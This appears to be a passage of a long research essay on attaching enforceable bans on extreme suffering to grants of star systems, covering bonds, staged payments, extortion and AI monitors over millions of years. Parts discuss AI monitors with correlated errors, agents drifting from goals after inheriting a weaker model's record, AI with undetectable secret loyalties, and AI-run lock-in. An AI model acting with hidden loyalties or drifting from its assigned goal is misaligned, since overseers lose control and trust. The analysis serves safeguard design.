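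Regulators may also be unwilling to seize a bond even when they have the right to. In 2015 Wyoming ordered a company to replace a $411 million self-bond, and the company went bankrupt before doing so. The state let it keep mining with no valid guarantee, because the company seemed more likely to pay for the cleanup if the mine stayed open. The company replaced the bond about 17 months after the order. A grantor could face the same choice if the community that broke the ban were also the only one able to look after the victims. Smaller penalties would be easier to enforce. Montana's law allows the state to draw on a bond in steps of up to $150,000 or a tenth of its value, whichever is less, when it must deal with an immediate danger.

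Delay has also weakened bonds. Montana's regulator had discretion to decide whether the Montana Tunnels mine was abandoned, and for years it decided that the mine was not, according to an October 2025 status report for the Montana Legislature. The state did not take the bonds until 2024. The campaign group MEIC's *Another mining company files for bankruptcy protection* gives a cleanup cost of at least $36.5 million against a bond of $19.7 million. GAO's November 2026 audit *Coal Mine Reclamation*, which has the same main title as the 2018 report, found that more than half of over 5,000 coal permits had produced no coal since 2000, and that companies had not restored hundreds of these sites. The federal regulator had lost 35 percent of its staff since 2024 and kept no data on how long restoration takes. Ward (2026) reports in *Hundreds of nonoperating Appalachian coal mines sit uncleaned*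 that regulators have neither forced companies to act nor proposed a systematic remedy.

If a bond falls due only when an official declares it due, the official can delay indefinitely. The grantor could instead make payments to the community depend on a yearly finding of compliance. If the finding did not arrive, the custodian would stop paying until someone had explained why.

A bond also fails if it is returned too early, because a community could keep the ban until then and break it afterwards. American permits for building on wetlands require developers to create new ones, but the guarantees usually last only five to ten years, which UC Davis School of Law (2023) considers too short to tell whether the new wetlands will work.

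### Releasing a share in stages

The grantor could hold back part of the share instead of taking a bond. It might give the temple builders one star now and others later, each after the monitor confirms that they are keeping the ban. The grantor may have to fight to seize a bond, but to withhold a star it only has to keep what it already controls.

Suppose the temple builders' share arrives in ten equal tranches, each worth 9.5 to them, and that a hell would be worth 5. A nearby custodian with a detection probability of 0.5 can deter them only while at least 10 is still to come. After eight tranches, 19 remains, which is enough. After the ninth, only 9.5 remains, which is slightly too little. After the tenth, the community can start its hell without losing any of its share.

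More tranches don't necessarily solve this. If the grantor releases half of what remains each time, the series never ends, but after four tranches the remainder is worth about 6, which is too little to maintain the incentive.

An endless series of equal tranches works better. If each is worth a, and one arrives every T years, then just after a delivery all the future ones together are worth

a/(e^(kT) − 1).

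If a community receives one tranche a century and discounts the future at 1 percent a year, all its future tranches together are worth only 0.58 of a tranche today. At 0.01 percent a year, they are worth more than 99. The method therefore suits patient communities, which are also the most likely to care about the far future. The interval between tranches has to be longer than the time it takes to detect a violation and stop the next delivery. If a community 100 light years away received a star every century on standing orders, it could collect at least one more star after breaking the ban.

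The grantor could also permanently keep a reserve, such as a few stars, and give the community the energy or products from it. Without this income, the community would have nothing in the reserve to lose, so the reserve would not deter violations. For the temple builders, the reserve would have to be worth 10 of their 95. It should be close enough for its custodian to act quickly, but too far away for the community to capture. If the community gets the full income while it complies, the reserve hardly lowers its residual share.

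Even these arrangements end, because stars burn out and the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach. As the last deliveries approach, the community has less to lose, so the monitor must still be able to refuse a program after the deliveries stop.

### Who gets the forfeited assets

If the grantor or the neighbours receive whatever a guilty community loses, they profit from finding it guilty. A neighbour that has long wanted a community's star, for example, might treat unexplained heat as stronger evidence of a violation than it is.

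Becker and Stigler discussed two ways of motivating enforcers, punishing them for bad work and rewarding them for success, and preferred the second. *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime* (2021) models how each affects innocent and guilty people, and concludes that the right balance between the two minimises theft. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* analyses an additional problem with rewarding success. A monitor that earns money for each detection earns less when people stop offending, so it has a reason not to watch too closely, and harsher penalties can then deter less.

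The custodian could destroy forfeited assets so that nobody profits, but this wastes them, and a rival might still make a false accusation just to weaken the community. It would be better to spend the assets on the victims, since rescued minds will need computers, care and somewhere to live. Anything left over could stay in trust for members of the community who had no part in the crime. Accusers could also post a bond, which they would lose if they had invented the evidence. They should lose nothing for an honest mistake, or people would stop reporting what they saw.

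### Members who did no wrong

When a community forfeits a common bond, all its members lose, including children and those who opposed the hell or never knew about it. With a delay of 200 years, the people who lose the bond may have been born long after the offenders died.

Collective loss gives members a reason to watch one another, and like the Latter-day Saints' church councils, they can see things that no outsider can. But it also gives them a reason to keep quiet. A woman who discovered a hell running on her community's computers would forfeit her own family's share of the future by reporting it. The grantor could make reporting easier by taking much less from a community that reports its own violation and by protecting the share of whoever comes forward.

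It could also collect from the guilty first. The people who control large amounts of computing could post personal bonds, and the common bond would be reserved for violations that the community's institutions had organised or concealed. If the temple builders are digital, seizing their computers could mean switching them off, so any bond should consist of spare capacity and future growth, never the machines that anyone lives on.

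These protections reduce B. A leader who doesn't care about other members will also discount their losses, so the bond may deter him less than the total suggests. A grantor that accepts this weaker deterrence has to make up for it with better detection.

### Threats

In the arrangements described so far, the community loses something if it breaks the ban. Paying it for keeping the ban instead attracts people who would never otherwise have thought of breaking it.

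Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss extortion in their essay for Forethought. In one case, Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice threatens to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources for uses he thinks worthless. Bob must either give up the resources or refuse, in which case the animals may suffer. Either way, he will probably think the world worse than if Alice had never been involved. In an ordinary trade, both sides can agree that the deal and the means of enforcing it left the world no worse.

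Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill's summary of the essay, adds that groups could bind themselves to produce something others find terrible, or even alter themselves so that they would really do it. A group that had altered itself would pass any test of sincerity. It would give an honest but useless answer to Ord's question about counterfactual trust, which in his example is whether Paul would have given up meat anyway.

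Moorhouse and MacAskill expect threats to do damage even if nobody ever carries one out. People with good values may be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to people who do. Moorhouse and MacAskill also don't think it's obvious that all the parties would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would be stable. They say they have not looked deeply into the subject. Public writing on it is scarce, partly because learning about threats can make them more likely.

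A grantor could invite extortion by trying to be fair. Suppose it wants every community to end up at least 95 percent as satisfied as it would be with an unrestricted star. The temple builders reach that level with one restricted star. A restricted star gives the Tribunal only a tenth of the satisfaction an unrestricted one would, so if its satisfaction grows in proportion to its stars, it needs nine and a half. The grantor therefore gives more to a community the more it wants suffering, which gives every other community a reason to develop or feign a desire to punish.

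### The baseline

A second star for the Tribunal could be compensation or a ransom, depending on what the Tribunal was entitled to at the start. If it was entitled to a star where it could torture tyrants, the ban on torture takes something away and the second star makes up for the loss. If it was entitled only to a star without torture, it is asking for a second star in return for not doing something it had no right to do. If it was entitled to nothing, any share is a gift, however small the share or strict the terms.

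The first baseline rewards people for wanting terrible things, and the last lets a grantor attach any terms it likes. The middle one is the most defensible, provided the ban is fair by the tests already described and also binds the grantor. A community that had to give up kneeling could rightly demand compensation, since the grantor had no good reason to forbid kneeling.

The grantor can check its offer by comparing it with what it would have given the same community if that community had never wanted to commit the forbidden act. A larger offer means the grantor is giving in to extortion, and a smaller one means the community is losing resources because of its beliefs.

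This also suggests that the grantor should compensate honest communities for the computing power that proofs take, the intrusion of inspections and the time spent on licences, since they bear these burdens for everyone's benefit. Bostrom and Shulman argue for compensating AI systems for restrictions that public safety requires, and their argument would apply to these communities too. But nobody should receive stars for giving up torment. A community can't increase its compensation for inspections by pretending to want a hell, though it might exaggerate how much the inspections bother it.

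The grantor can be an extortionist too. "Accept our terms or get nothing" is a threat if the community could have settled the star without help and the grantor is blocking it. The grantor has a good reason to insist on the ban, which protects minds who can't protect themselves, but it shouldn't profit when a community refuses. If it keeps the shares of communities that refuse, it has a reason to write terms that nobody can accept. It could hold those shares in trust instead.

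### Ways to make threats unprofitable

The simplest remedy is to fix the size of each share before anyone has said what they want it for, so that announcing a plan for a hell brings no extra stars. The rule for dividing shares has to depend on something hard to manipulate afterwards. For example, a share for each person would reward digital communities for copying their members, unless the grantor counted everyone on a date that had already passed. Agreeing early may also help with Moorhouse and MacAskill's doubt about a legal system, because groups that don't yet know whether they will make or receive threats have more reason to ban them.

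Communities could still trade later, for example by swapping nearby galaxies for distant ones, without either side selling restraint. But a complete ban on paying for restraint would go too far, because it would forbid the trade between Ord's Victoria and Paul. The grantor could allow payments for giving up lawful habits that existed before the cut-off date, but not for refraining from causing severe suffering, which the grant's conditions already forbid.

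Grants in kind can separate sincere believers from pretenders, because an extortionist who only wants more stars has no use for an archive of the tyrants' victims or a hell full of figures that feel nothing. The grantor can therefore offer such substitutes generously without attracting many false claims.

A monitor that controls a community's computers removes most of the danger of extortion by that community, because a threat to run a hell isn't credible if the monitor would block it. The grantor could also treat the threat itself as a breach and keep some of the bond. It would have to define a threat narrowly, as an offer to refrain from causing suffering in return for payment. Otherwise, a sect that only preached eternal torment could lose its share for its beliefs.

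Tobias Baumann proposed a stranger defence in 2018, called a surrogate goal. The potential victim of extortion deliberately acquires a new aversion to something harmless, strong enough that an extortionist would threaten that instead. If the extortionist then carried out the threat, nobody would suffer. The idea seems hard to apply to a grantor made up of thousands of groups, because they would all have to convince the extortionist that their new aversion was real.

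The hardest case is a community beyond the monitor's reach, with strong defences, that demands a star in return for not running a hell. The case for agreeing is that the victims would be real and a star is a small thing to give up, but agreeing could encourage others who hear of the deal to make the same threat. Suppose one community sincerely wants a hell, and giving it a star encourages 100 others to build the machinery for a credible threat. If only 2 percent of those threats end in a hell, through accident or failed negotiations, the deal has prevented one hell and caused two. The calculation would favour agreeing if no one else could learn of the deal, or if no one else could copy the threat.

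The grantor therefore has good reason to commit in advance to refusing, though keeping that commitment would be agonising if someone tested it. Distance makes the commitment a little easier to keep. An extortionist 100 light years away has to wait 200 years for an answer, so the discounting that makes a remote bond so weak also makes the ransom worth less to an impatient extortionist.

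## Keeping conditions in force and open to correction over long times

A bond deters a community only as long as someone enforces the rule behind it. Utah's constitution has banned plural marriage for 130 years, a long time for a law, but the temple builders' star could shine for billions of years. In that time, the people who wrote a ban may die, and their successors may forget its purpose or discover that it was a mistake.

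### How a rule could last for millions of years

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could keep almost any rule in force for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. Past governments lost control because leaders died, supporters rebelled or foreigners invaded. An institution run by loyal software would have no ageing leaders and would not depend on human supporters.

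Such an institution would need to store the rule without errors. In the comments on the forum version of *AGI and Lock-In*, Finnveden calculates from a typical error rate for computer memory that a single bit has only a 0.4 percent chance of staying unchanged for a billion years. But if the computer keeps five copies of every bit and resets them each day to the majority value, a petabyte (a million gigabytes) has a 99.99 percent chance of lasting a billion years without one error. Keeping the archive at five sites protects it from earthquakes and accidents. Together, these measures take 25 times the original storage, which is still a small amount if they cover only a few crucial files.

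Preserving a rule's exact wording doesn't settle cases its writers never considered. The institution could therefore also store minds that understand the rule, either emulations of the people who wrote it or AIs that have discussed many borderline cases with them, and run a fresh copy for each hard case. The institution's working AIs have to keep learning, which might change their goals, so it would often reset them to a tested state and have less experienced copies check their decisions.

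It would also have to prevent anyone from overthrowing it. With enough loyal AIs, it could assign one to watch each person, though Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think much less surveillance would probably be enough. It might only need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power, or leaving for unclaimed parts of space.

They argue that such permanence is feasible, without claiming it is likely. They assume that people learn to make AI reliably pursue the intended goals, and that the institution starts with military and economic dominance nobody can contest. They consider the argument solid on storage and defence but are less sure about goals, because they can't rule out every source of drift. They also leave open what would happen if the institution met an alien civilisation. A grantor may never have uncontested dominance at a distant star, so it would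 depend on embedded monitors that got there first.

They acknowledge that resetting minds and testing them under stress, as their methods do, would be seriously wrong if the minds were human, and that AIs may matter morally too. This also creates a problem for a ban on suffering in particular, because a monitor that put thousands of copies of its successor through simulated crises could be breaking the rule it enforces. The ban should therefore cover the monitor's own software.

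### The arithmetic of rare failures

Even a tiny yearly risk adds up. If a monitor has the same chance q of failing permanently each year, its chance of lasting T years is (1 − q)^T. The table applies this formula to a million years, first for one monitor and then for a thousand that guard different communities, fail independently, and must all last the full period.

| Chance that a monitor fails in a given year | One monitor lasts a million years | All thousand last a million years |
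|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 37% | Practically zero |
| 1 in 10 million | 90% | Practically zero |
| 1 in 1 billion | 99.9% | 37% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 99.99% | 90% |

Nobody could easily confirm that a monitor was this reliable. To be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below 1 in 10 million a year, engineers would have to run a million copies for about 30 years without a failure. Even then, they would have tested it only against the attacks and accidents of those 30 years.

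Monitors that repair one another can be far more reliable than any one of them. Suppose nine monitors guard one community and act by majority vote, and each has a 1 percent chance of failing in any year. If the others restore every failed monitor at the end of each year, the system fails only when five or more break down in the same year. The chance of that is about 1 in 80 million per year, so nine monitors are enough to meet the target for a single community. Thirteen would meet the much stricter target for each of a thousand communities.

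This depends on the monitors failing independently. If one failure in a thousand has a cause that disables all nine at once, that will happen about once every 100,000 years. The chance of lasting a million years then falls to about 1 in 22,000, and adding monitors doesn't raise it.

Archivists have studied the same problem. Baker, Shah and colleagues, in *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage*, estimate the average time until a system loses every copy of its data as

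M × (αM/R)^(r−1).

Here r is the number of copies, M is the average time before one fails, and R is the time needed to repair it. The factor α is 1 if the copies fail independently, and smaller the more one failure raises the chance of others. If M is 100 years and R is one year, each extra independent copy makes the data last 100 times longer. If α is 0.01, an extra copy doesn't make the data last any longer. Repairs from another star are also slow. A monitor near Alpha Centauri that needs new software from Earth waits at least 8.74 years, so each extra copy multiplies the lifetime by about 11 at best.

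Hidden faults are especially dangerous because nobody knows to repair them. In one of Baker, Shah and colleagues' examples, a pair of disks that nobody checks loses its data after 32 years on average. Checking the disks three times a year extends this to more than 6,000 years, or about 600 if α is 0.1. A corrupted monitor that behaves normally until someone submits a hell for approval has a hidden fault, so monitors should keep testing one another with realistic fake requests.

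Repair can spread failures. If a monitor can overwrite its neighbour's software, whoever corrupts one monitor may be able to corrupt them all. It would be safer for each monitor to restore itself from a sealed original copy of its software that no other monitor can change.

### Monitors that think alike

AI monitors may share mistakes even if different companies build them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, whereas random guessing would produce a match a third of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A grantor would naturally choose the most accurate monitors available, and those may be the most likely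 to share mistakes.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In earlier research on human forecasters, the figure is typically 0.1 to 0.3. The comparison across studies is rough, but the gap is large.

Mistakes can also pass from one generation of monitors to the next. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told AI agents to maximise profits in a simulated stock market while messages urged them to cut emissions instead. The newer models, all from 2025, kept to their goal almost perfectly. But several drifted when they had to continue from the decision record of a weaker model that had already drifted. Some identified the correct goal and still failed to pursue it properly. GPT-5.1 was the only model tested that consistently resisted drifting. A new monitor should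 therefore learn its task from the original rule before it sees how its predecessor applied that rule.

### New kinds of mind

Suppose that after 400,000 years the temple builders' descendants invent a "choir", a million tiny minds linked so closely that they may form a single large one. Each tiny mind feels a brief discomfort well below the cap on severity, but if the choir is one mind, it may be in agony. The clause forbids severe suffering "in any system", but its drafters never considered whether "system" here means each tiny mind or the whole choir.

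The stored judges could rule on this. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest waking many copies of a judge and giving each the facts and arguments in a different order. If the verdict depends on the order, it reflects the briefing rather than the rule. They would also check whether a less informed copy, hearing a fair summary of the verdict, would say that it broke a rule that the people who wrote it never wanted broken. If the copies can't agree, the institution can choose an option that is certainly not a catastrophe, which here means refusing to license the choir.

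One proposal is to have a central source interpret complicated rules, because local interpreters may gradually come to disagree. But a community 100 light years from the centre would wait 200 years for an answer. A local judge could give a provisional ruling in the meantime, provided the ruling erred towards caution and the centre could overturn it.

It is less clear that the minds of the people who wrote the rule should have the last word. They know what the rule was meant to achieve, but they also preserve its writers' errors. A stored copy of John Locke that never learned anything new would still say that killing a calf injures nobody. If the copy is allowed to learn, whoever chooses what to teach it can influence its verdict. For example, the choir's makers understand it best but want it approved, and its members may have been designed to say they are happy.

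A reasonable compromise would be to divide the decision. The stored judges would say what the rule is for, independent researchers would say what the new minds are probably like, and the community would need approval from both.

That would not protect against a flaw in reasoning that everyone shares. In the discussion of *AGI and Lock-In*, Wei Dai imagines a civilisation devoted to maximising pleasure. One of its AIs finds a seemingly convincing argument for a more efficient way to produce pleasure. But the argument exploits a weakness in how all the AIs think, and the new design produces something other than pleasure. Error correction can't catch this, because every copy is working as intended. Similarly, a clever but false proof that choirs feel nothing could persuade the judges at every star.

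Finnveden broadly agrees, and suggests repeating the reasoning under many conditions and having many people and AIs review it. Another option is to forbid AIs to do anything resembling philosophy, which Finnveden thinks would be a bad idea. Under that rule, a civilisation that had banned suffering would never find out if its definition of suffering was wrong.

### When the ban is wrong

A flawed ban can do harm for as long as it stays in force, which might be a million years. A ban that is too narrow permits minds that suffer in ways its drafters didn't recognise, while one that is too wide prevents happy lives and may leave some communities with almost nothing they value. The grantor therefore needs ways to amend the ban, but anyone who wants to inflict extreme suffering or suppress a rival can try to use the same methods.

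**Sunset clauses and temporary commitments.** In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill recommends that major new laws and institutions expire unless reauthorised, especially where nobody yet knows enough to decide well. Thomas Jefferson thought every law "naturally expires at the end of 19 years". Intelsat, the first global communications satellite network, began under interim agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Negotiations on permanent terms began five years later. MacAskill suggests that a law could also expire after a set amount of computation. This would suit digital minds, because those running a thousand times faster than humans would experience 20,000 years during a 20-year term.

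If a ban on hells needs periodic renewal, the danger is that inaction ends it. A ban that comes up for renewal every 20 years needs 50,000 renewals to last a million years. If each vote has a 99.9 percent chance of success, the ban will almost certainly lapse within the first few tens of thousands of years. For the ban to have a 90 percent chance of lasting a million years, each vote could have at most about a 1 in 475,000 chance of failing. Anyone able to block a single vote could also demand concessions in exchange for letting it pass.

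Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that developers who expect a limit on AI to expire can prepare while they wait. If a ban on torment had an expiry date, people who wanted to make a hell could likewise build everything they needed and wait. Finke surveys eight treaties on weapons and the environment and finds that none specifies what would have to be achieved for it to end. Most of their exit terms concern members who want to leave early. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 under a clause about "extraordinary events", and North Korea used a similar clause to leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. A right to leave may persuade states to sign a treaty, but a ban on torment would not really bind a community that could withdraw from it.

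**Amendment by supermajority.** If three-quarters of a thousand communities must approve a change, a rival has to win over 750 of them to abolish the ban. But 251 communities can keep a mistaken ban in force forever, and they may want to if it bans a rival's way of life. Counting votes by population makes the vote easier to capture, because a digital community can copy its members. MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) adds that people will be able to choose the preferences of the beings they create, so a ruler could design a population that sincerely supports the regime. The minds that the ban protects, or wrongly fails to protect, would usually have no vote.

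**Expert judgment.** A council of researchers could decide when new evidence justifies a change. This gives people a reason to seek control of the council, and Finke warns that interested parties will work to satisfy whatever test it sets, whether or not doing so serves the test's purpose. If the test is a long period without incidents, someone who wants to keep the rule can cause an incident.

**Review after reflection.** MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, suggests starting with a short period of deliberation that the participants can extend. A global convention might spend a month writing a constitution that lasts only a year, then renegotiate it with better information. The process could take months or thousands of years, depending on how hard the questions turned out to be. Jacob Watts objected in the comments that a series of constitutions, each lasting longer than the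 one before, could gradually become permanent.

MacAskill describes the same danger as "lock-in escape velocity". A government that can secure its power for 10 years may use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. If the terms kept doubling, the seventeenth would bring its total time in power past a million years. Each of the first two extensions might look reasonable.

These devices work better when they apply to different parts of the condition. The core ban on severe suffering should have no expiry date, since almost any plausible mistake will be in its definitions. The lists of approved programs, the 1 percent threshold and the tests for consciousness should be reviewed regularly, with the old versions staying in force until the parties agree on new ones. In its report, Forethought similarly sees a case for institutions that resist all change except from a few approved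 sources, such as voting or moral reflection.

The grantor could also make it quicker to add a protection than to remove one. If researchers find signs that an approved kind of mind suffers, the monitor should be able to immediately stop more such minds from being created. But a hostile researcher could exploit this power to stop a digital community from having children, so the suspension should lapse after a few years unless neutral judges confirm it. Removing a protection might require two votes a century apart. A faction that gained control would then have to keep it for a century to remove a protection, but removing a mistaken protection would take just as long.

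### Limiting the enforcer

A system that can stop a hell anywhere can also stop anything else, so whoever controlled it could forbid a religion, forbid a rival to have children, or force communities to build hells. MacAskill thinks the people most likely to become global dictators are also more likely than average to be sadistic or psychopathic, and that some might torture their enemies for entertainment. Citing an article on AI-enabled coups by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, he also warns that AI systems could have secret loyalties that nobody can detect. A corrupt designer could build such a loyalty into a monitor before it left Earth, and the monitor might enforce the ban for 10,000 years before anyone gave it a different order.

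The simplest limit is a narrow mandate, under which the monitor would enforce one ban and have no authority over trade, worship or government. Its hardware should enforce this limit too, because a monitor that can read every mind can also look for dissent, even if its instructions forbid it. One way to do this is to use the sealed inspector described earlier, which can report only a single yes or no. Mandates also tend to grow, and MacAskill worries that a few minimal moral norms could lead step by step to much more thorough control. Extending the mandate should therefore require at least as much agreement as removing a protection does.

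Control can also be divided. MacAskill suggests buying military AI from several providers and having several branches of government oversee it. Finke mentions proposals for the parties to an AI agreement to hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could halt it by withholding a key.

Requiring more keyholders to agree before a program is halted protects innocent communities, but makes it easier for a hell to survive. Suppose each of seven keyholders has an independent 10 percent chance of being corrupt. If any one of them can halt a program, a hell will survive only if all seven are corrupt, a chance of 1 in 10 million. But there is a 52 percent chance that at least one is corrupt and could shut down an innocent community. If four have to agree, each failure has about a 0.3 percent chance. A single keyholder could perhaps be allowed to pause a new program for a week,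 with four needed to stop it permanently.

The most promising limit is to let the monitor block acts but not command them. It could refuse to run a hell, for example, but couldn't order the temple builders to build a different temple. *Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) proposes AI agents that generally obey their owners but refuse to do anything that breaks a particular treaty. Such an agent would consider whether an action was lawful before taking it. *Mind The Gap* (2026) notes that this assumes an AI can reflect on a legal question and reach a decision.

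This distinction no longer holds if people depend on what the monitor can block. A monitor can force a digital community to do almost anything if it can threaten to switch off the community's computers. The embedded monitor described earlier poses this danger because it controls the power supply and the only chip factory. The grantor could give inspection, the factory and the power supply to three separate systems, and design the machines so that none of these systems can shut down existing residents. A dispute would then stop new programs from starting, but the residents would carry on with their lives. The drawback is that a hell wrongly registered as a home would also be harder to shut down.

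The grantor must also decide whether one central system should command all the monitors. Suppose there are a thousand communities, and any monitor, central or local, has a 10 percent chance of failing or being captured within a million years. With separate monitors, about a hundred communities will lose their protection in that time. With a central system, there is a 90 percent chance that none will and a 10 percent chance that all will. The expected number is a hundred in both cases. But with separate monitors, the roughly nine hundred communities that are still protected can take in people who escape from the others and send a replacement monitor to any community willing to accept one. If the central system fails, no community will be outside its control and able to do either.

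## Deciding between exclusion, conditional inclusion and full inclusion

Monitors fail, bonds fall short and the definition of suffering may be wrong, so a conditional share always carries some risk of a hell. The grantor has to judge whether the share is worth that risk, and whether the ban is worth what it costs. Six quantities are enough for a rough answer:

- G is the good that the grantor expects from an unrestricted share, leaving aside any forbidden suffering.
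- r is the fraction of that good that survives the ban.
- S is the harm if the community devotes its whole share to forbidden suffering.
- s is the fraction of S that the grantor expects without enforcement.
- l, the leak, is the fraction that it expects with enforcement.
- E is the cost of enforcement, including the danger that someone captures the monitor.

If exclusion scores 0, the other two options score

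full inclusion = G − sS

conditional inclusion = rG − lS − E

Conditional inclusion is better than exclusion when rG > lS + E, that is, when the surviving good exceeds the remaining harm plus the resources spent on enforcement. It is better than full inclusion when (s − l)S > (1 − r)G + E, that is, when the harm that enforcement prevents exceeds the good that the ban destroys plus the resources spent on enforcement.

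G is an average over the moral views the grantor takes seriously. If the grantor thinks a planet of wild animals is equally likely to be worth 160 or nothing, G is 80. Earlier, r measured a community's gains by its own standards. Using the same fraction for the grantor simplifies the calculation but often makes the conditional share look worse than it is. A ban on torment may deny a retributive faith much of what it wants, while a grantor that sees no good in torment loses nothing from the ban.

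### Four communities

The figures below are invented. S is 1,000 for all four communities, because a star system full of torment is about equally bad whoever runs it.

| Community | G | r | s | l | E | Full inclusion | Conditional inclusion | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contemplative order | 100 | 0.95 | 0.2% | 0.01% | 5 | 98 | 89.9 | Full inclusion |
| Wilderness society | 80 | 0.6 | 5% | 0.5% | 5 | 30 | 38 | Conditional inclusion |
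| Retributive faith | 60 | 0.7 | 40% | 1% | 10 | −340 | 22 | Conditional inclusion |
| Group that wants only cruelty | 10 | 0 | 90% | 1% | 10 | −890 | −20 | Exclusion |

The contemplative order wants monasteries and silence. The monitor's inspections would disturb the silence and prevent very little harm. But the result changes if s exceeds l by more than 1 percentage point, and the order's descendants could easily become that dangerous over a million years.

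Excusing the order from monitoring because of what it believes is also uncomfortable. Locke predicted atheists' conduct from their beliefs too, and he was wrong. A group that wanted to create a hell could also pretend to be contemplative. The grantor therefore has good reason to send a monitor with everyone, perhaps a less intrusive one where the risk seems low.

For the wilderness society, the choice between conditional and full inclusion is close, because both would score 30 if r were 0.5 instead of 0.6. For the retributive faith, the choice depends on the leak, because conditional inclusion scores below exclusion once l exceeds 3.2 percent.

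For the cruel group, a conditional share is nearly the same as exclusion. As r approaches zero, the score approaches −lS − E, which is slightly worse than exclusion because the grantor has to spend resources guarding a place where nothing good happens. The grantor can still let the group hold the title to an empty star, as recommended earlier for a sect that wanted only a hell. As long as nobody ships computers there, l and E stay close to zero.

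The choice also narrows to two options when enforcement doesn't work. If l rises to equal s, conditional inclusion allows as much suffering as full inclusion and scores (1 − r)G + E lower. With an ineffective monitor, the retributive faith's conditional share would score −368, 28 lower than full inclusion. The grantor should then choose between exclusion and full inclusion, and for this faith it should choose exclusion.

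### How heavily suffering counts

S is the least certain figure in the table. Moral views that disagree about suffering have no common unit, so averaging them requires deciding how to put them on one scale.

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* gives an example with three views, each with a one-third chance of being right. The first sets no limit on how good or bad a future can be, the second limits both, and the third limits only the good. All three put the best feasible future at 1 and extinction at 0, but they disagree about two other outcomes:

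| View | Value of a utopia confined to our solar system | Value of the worst feasible future |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | 0.0001 | −1 |
| Both limited | 0.8 | −1 |
| Only good limited | 0.8 | −10,000 |

This scale assumes that the gap between extinction and the best future is the same size on all three views. On average, the worst future is then about 6,250 times as bad as the small utopia is good. If the gap between extinction and the worst future is assumed to be the same size instead, the ratio falls to less than 4, even though the views themselves haven't changed. Forethought rejects both scales because they make a view's influence depend on how large the universe turns out to be, and finds that more plausible methods still give different answers about which options are best.

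A grantor can't settle this by calculation, but it can test its decision with several weights. If it counts suffering four times as heavily as in the table of communities, the retributive faith's conditional share falls to −8, so exclusion is better. At ten times, the wilderness society's conditional share falls to −7, and the contemplative order scores higher with a monitor (89) than without one (80).

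### When a small leak cancels everything

The comparison so far has assumed that each unit of harm cancels one unit of good. Many people think value has an upper limit, so a second paradise adds less than the first. On that view, it matters a great deal whether the grantor adds up good and bad separately or together.

Suppose x star systems of flourishing are worth 1 − 2^(−x). One system is then worth half the maximum value of 1, and two are worth three-quarters. Suffering follows the same formula with a minus sign. Now imagine a civilisation that settles all 10^22 reachable stars, with extreme suffering around one and flourishing around the rest.

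- Added separately, the good comes to almost exactly 1 and the bad to −0.5, so the total is 0.5. With ten hells, the total is about 0.001.
- Added together, the one hell cancels one good system before anyone applies the limit. The total is still practically 1, and ten hells make no visible difference either.

Forethought uses the same proportion, one part in 10^22, to show how demanding the separate method is. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill apply the distinction to threats that people carry out. If these threats take up a small but meaningful fraction of resources, they consider a mostly great future likely only if value has an upper limit, good and bad count together, and bad doesn't weigh much more than good. A leak of the same fraction of resources would have the same effect.

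The order of grants also matters under the separate method. The first community to receive a star adds 0.5. If 1 percent of its resources go to torment, that subtracts only about 0.007, so the grant is worthwhile. But if ten good systems already exist, an eleventh adds only about 0.0005, and the same amount of torment subtracts 14 times as much. A grantor using this method should therefore admit the safest communities first and stop early.

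Adding good and bad together seems to avoid this problem but has strange results of its own. If a million galaxies of torment were balanced by just enough good galaxies, the future would be no better than extinction, yet adding one utopia around one star would make it mostly great. Adding good and bad separately also has an odd result if there is a limit on how bad things can get, because in a terrible enough universe, more hells would hardly matter. Forethought therefore finds it least implausible, among views with an upper limit, to add good and bad separately and set no meaningful limit on the bad. A grantor that agrees should demand an extremely small leak.

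### If exclusion is an injustice

The comparison gives exclusion a score of 0, which assumes that refusing a community a star wrongs nobody. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives reasons to doubt this in an essay from the series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. He imagines a sect of kind, law-abiding people who mainly want to fill their houses and warehouses with paperclips. By ordinary liberal standards this is their own business, like stamp collecting, even if their neighbours find it pointless. He uses the sect as a stand-in for AI systems with unusual values, and argues that different values alone don't justify excluding anyone from a shared society.

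Carlsmith also points out that distant galaxies are not "ours" in any meaningful sense. A grantor may have no better claim to a distant star than someone it excludes, so refusing them the star is more than withholding a gift.

If wrongful exclusion is an injustice of size J, exclusion scores −J, and conditional inclusion beats it when rG + J > lS + E. With J at 50, the retributive faith could be included with a leak of up to 8.2 percent instead of 3.2 percent. But the minds in that leak would suffer so that the grantor could avoid wronging someone else. It seems better to use J to decide close cases, and to require the grantor to justify a refusal, than to let J offset more torment.

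Carlsmith's argument doesn't protect the cruel group. He distinguishes peaceful paperclip makers from sadists who want to use their backyards as torture chambers, and says that owning a backyard doesn't give anyone the right to abuse digital minds there. So J is small or zero for a group that wants only to be cruel, but it could be large for the retributive faith, because most of its plans are harmless.

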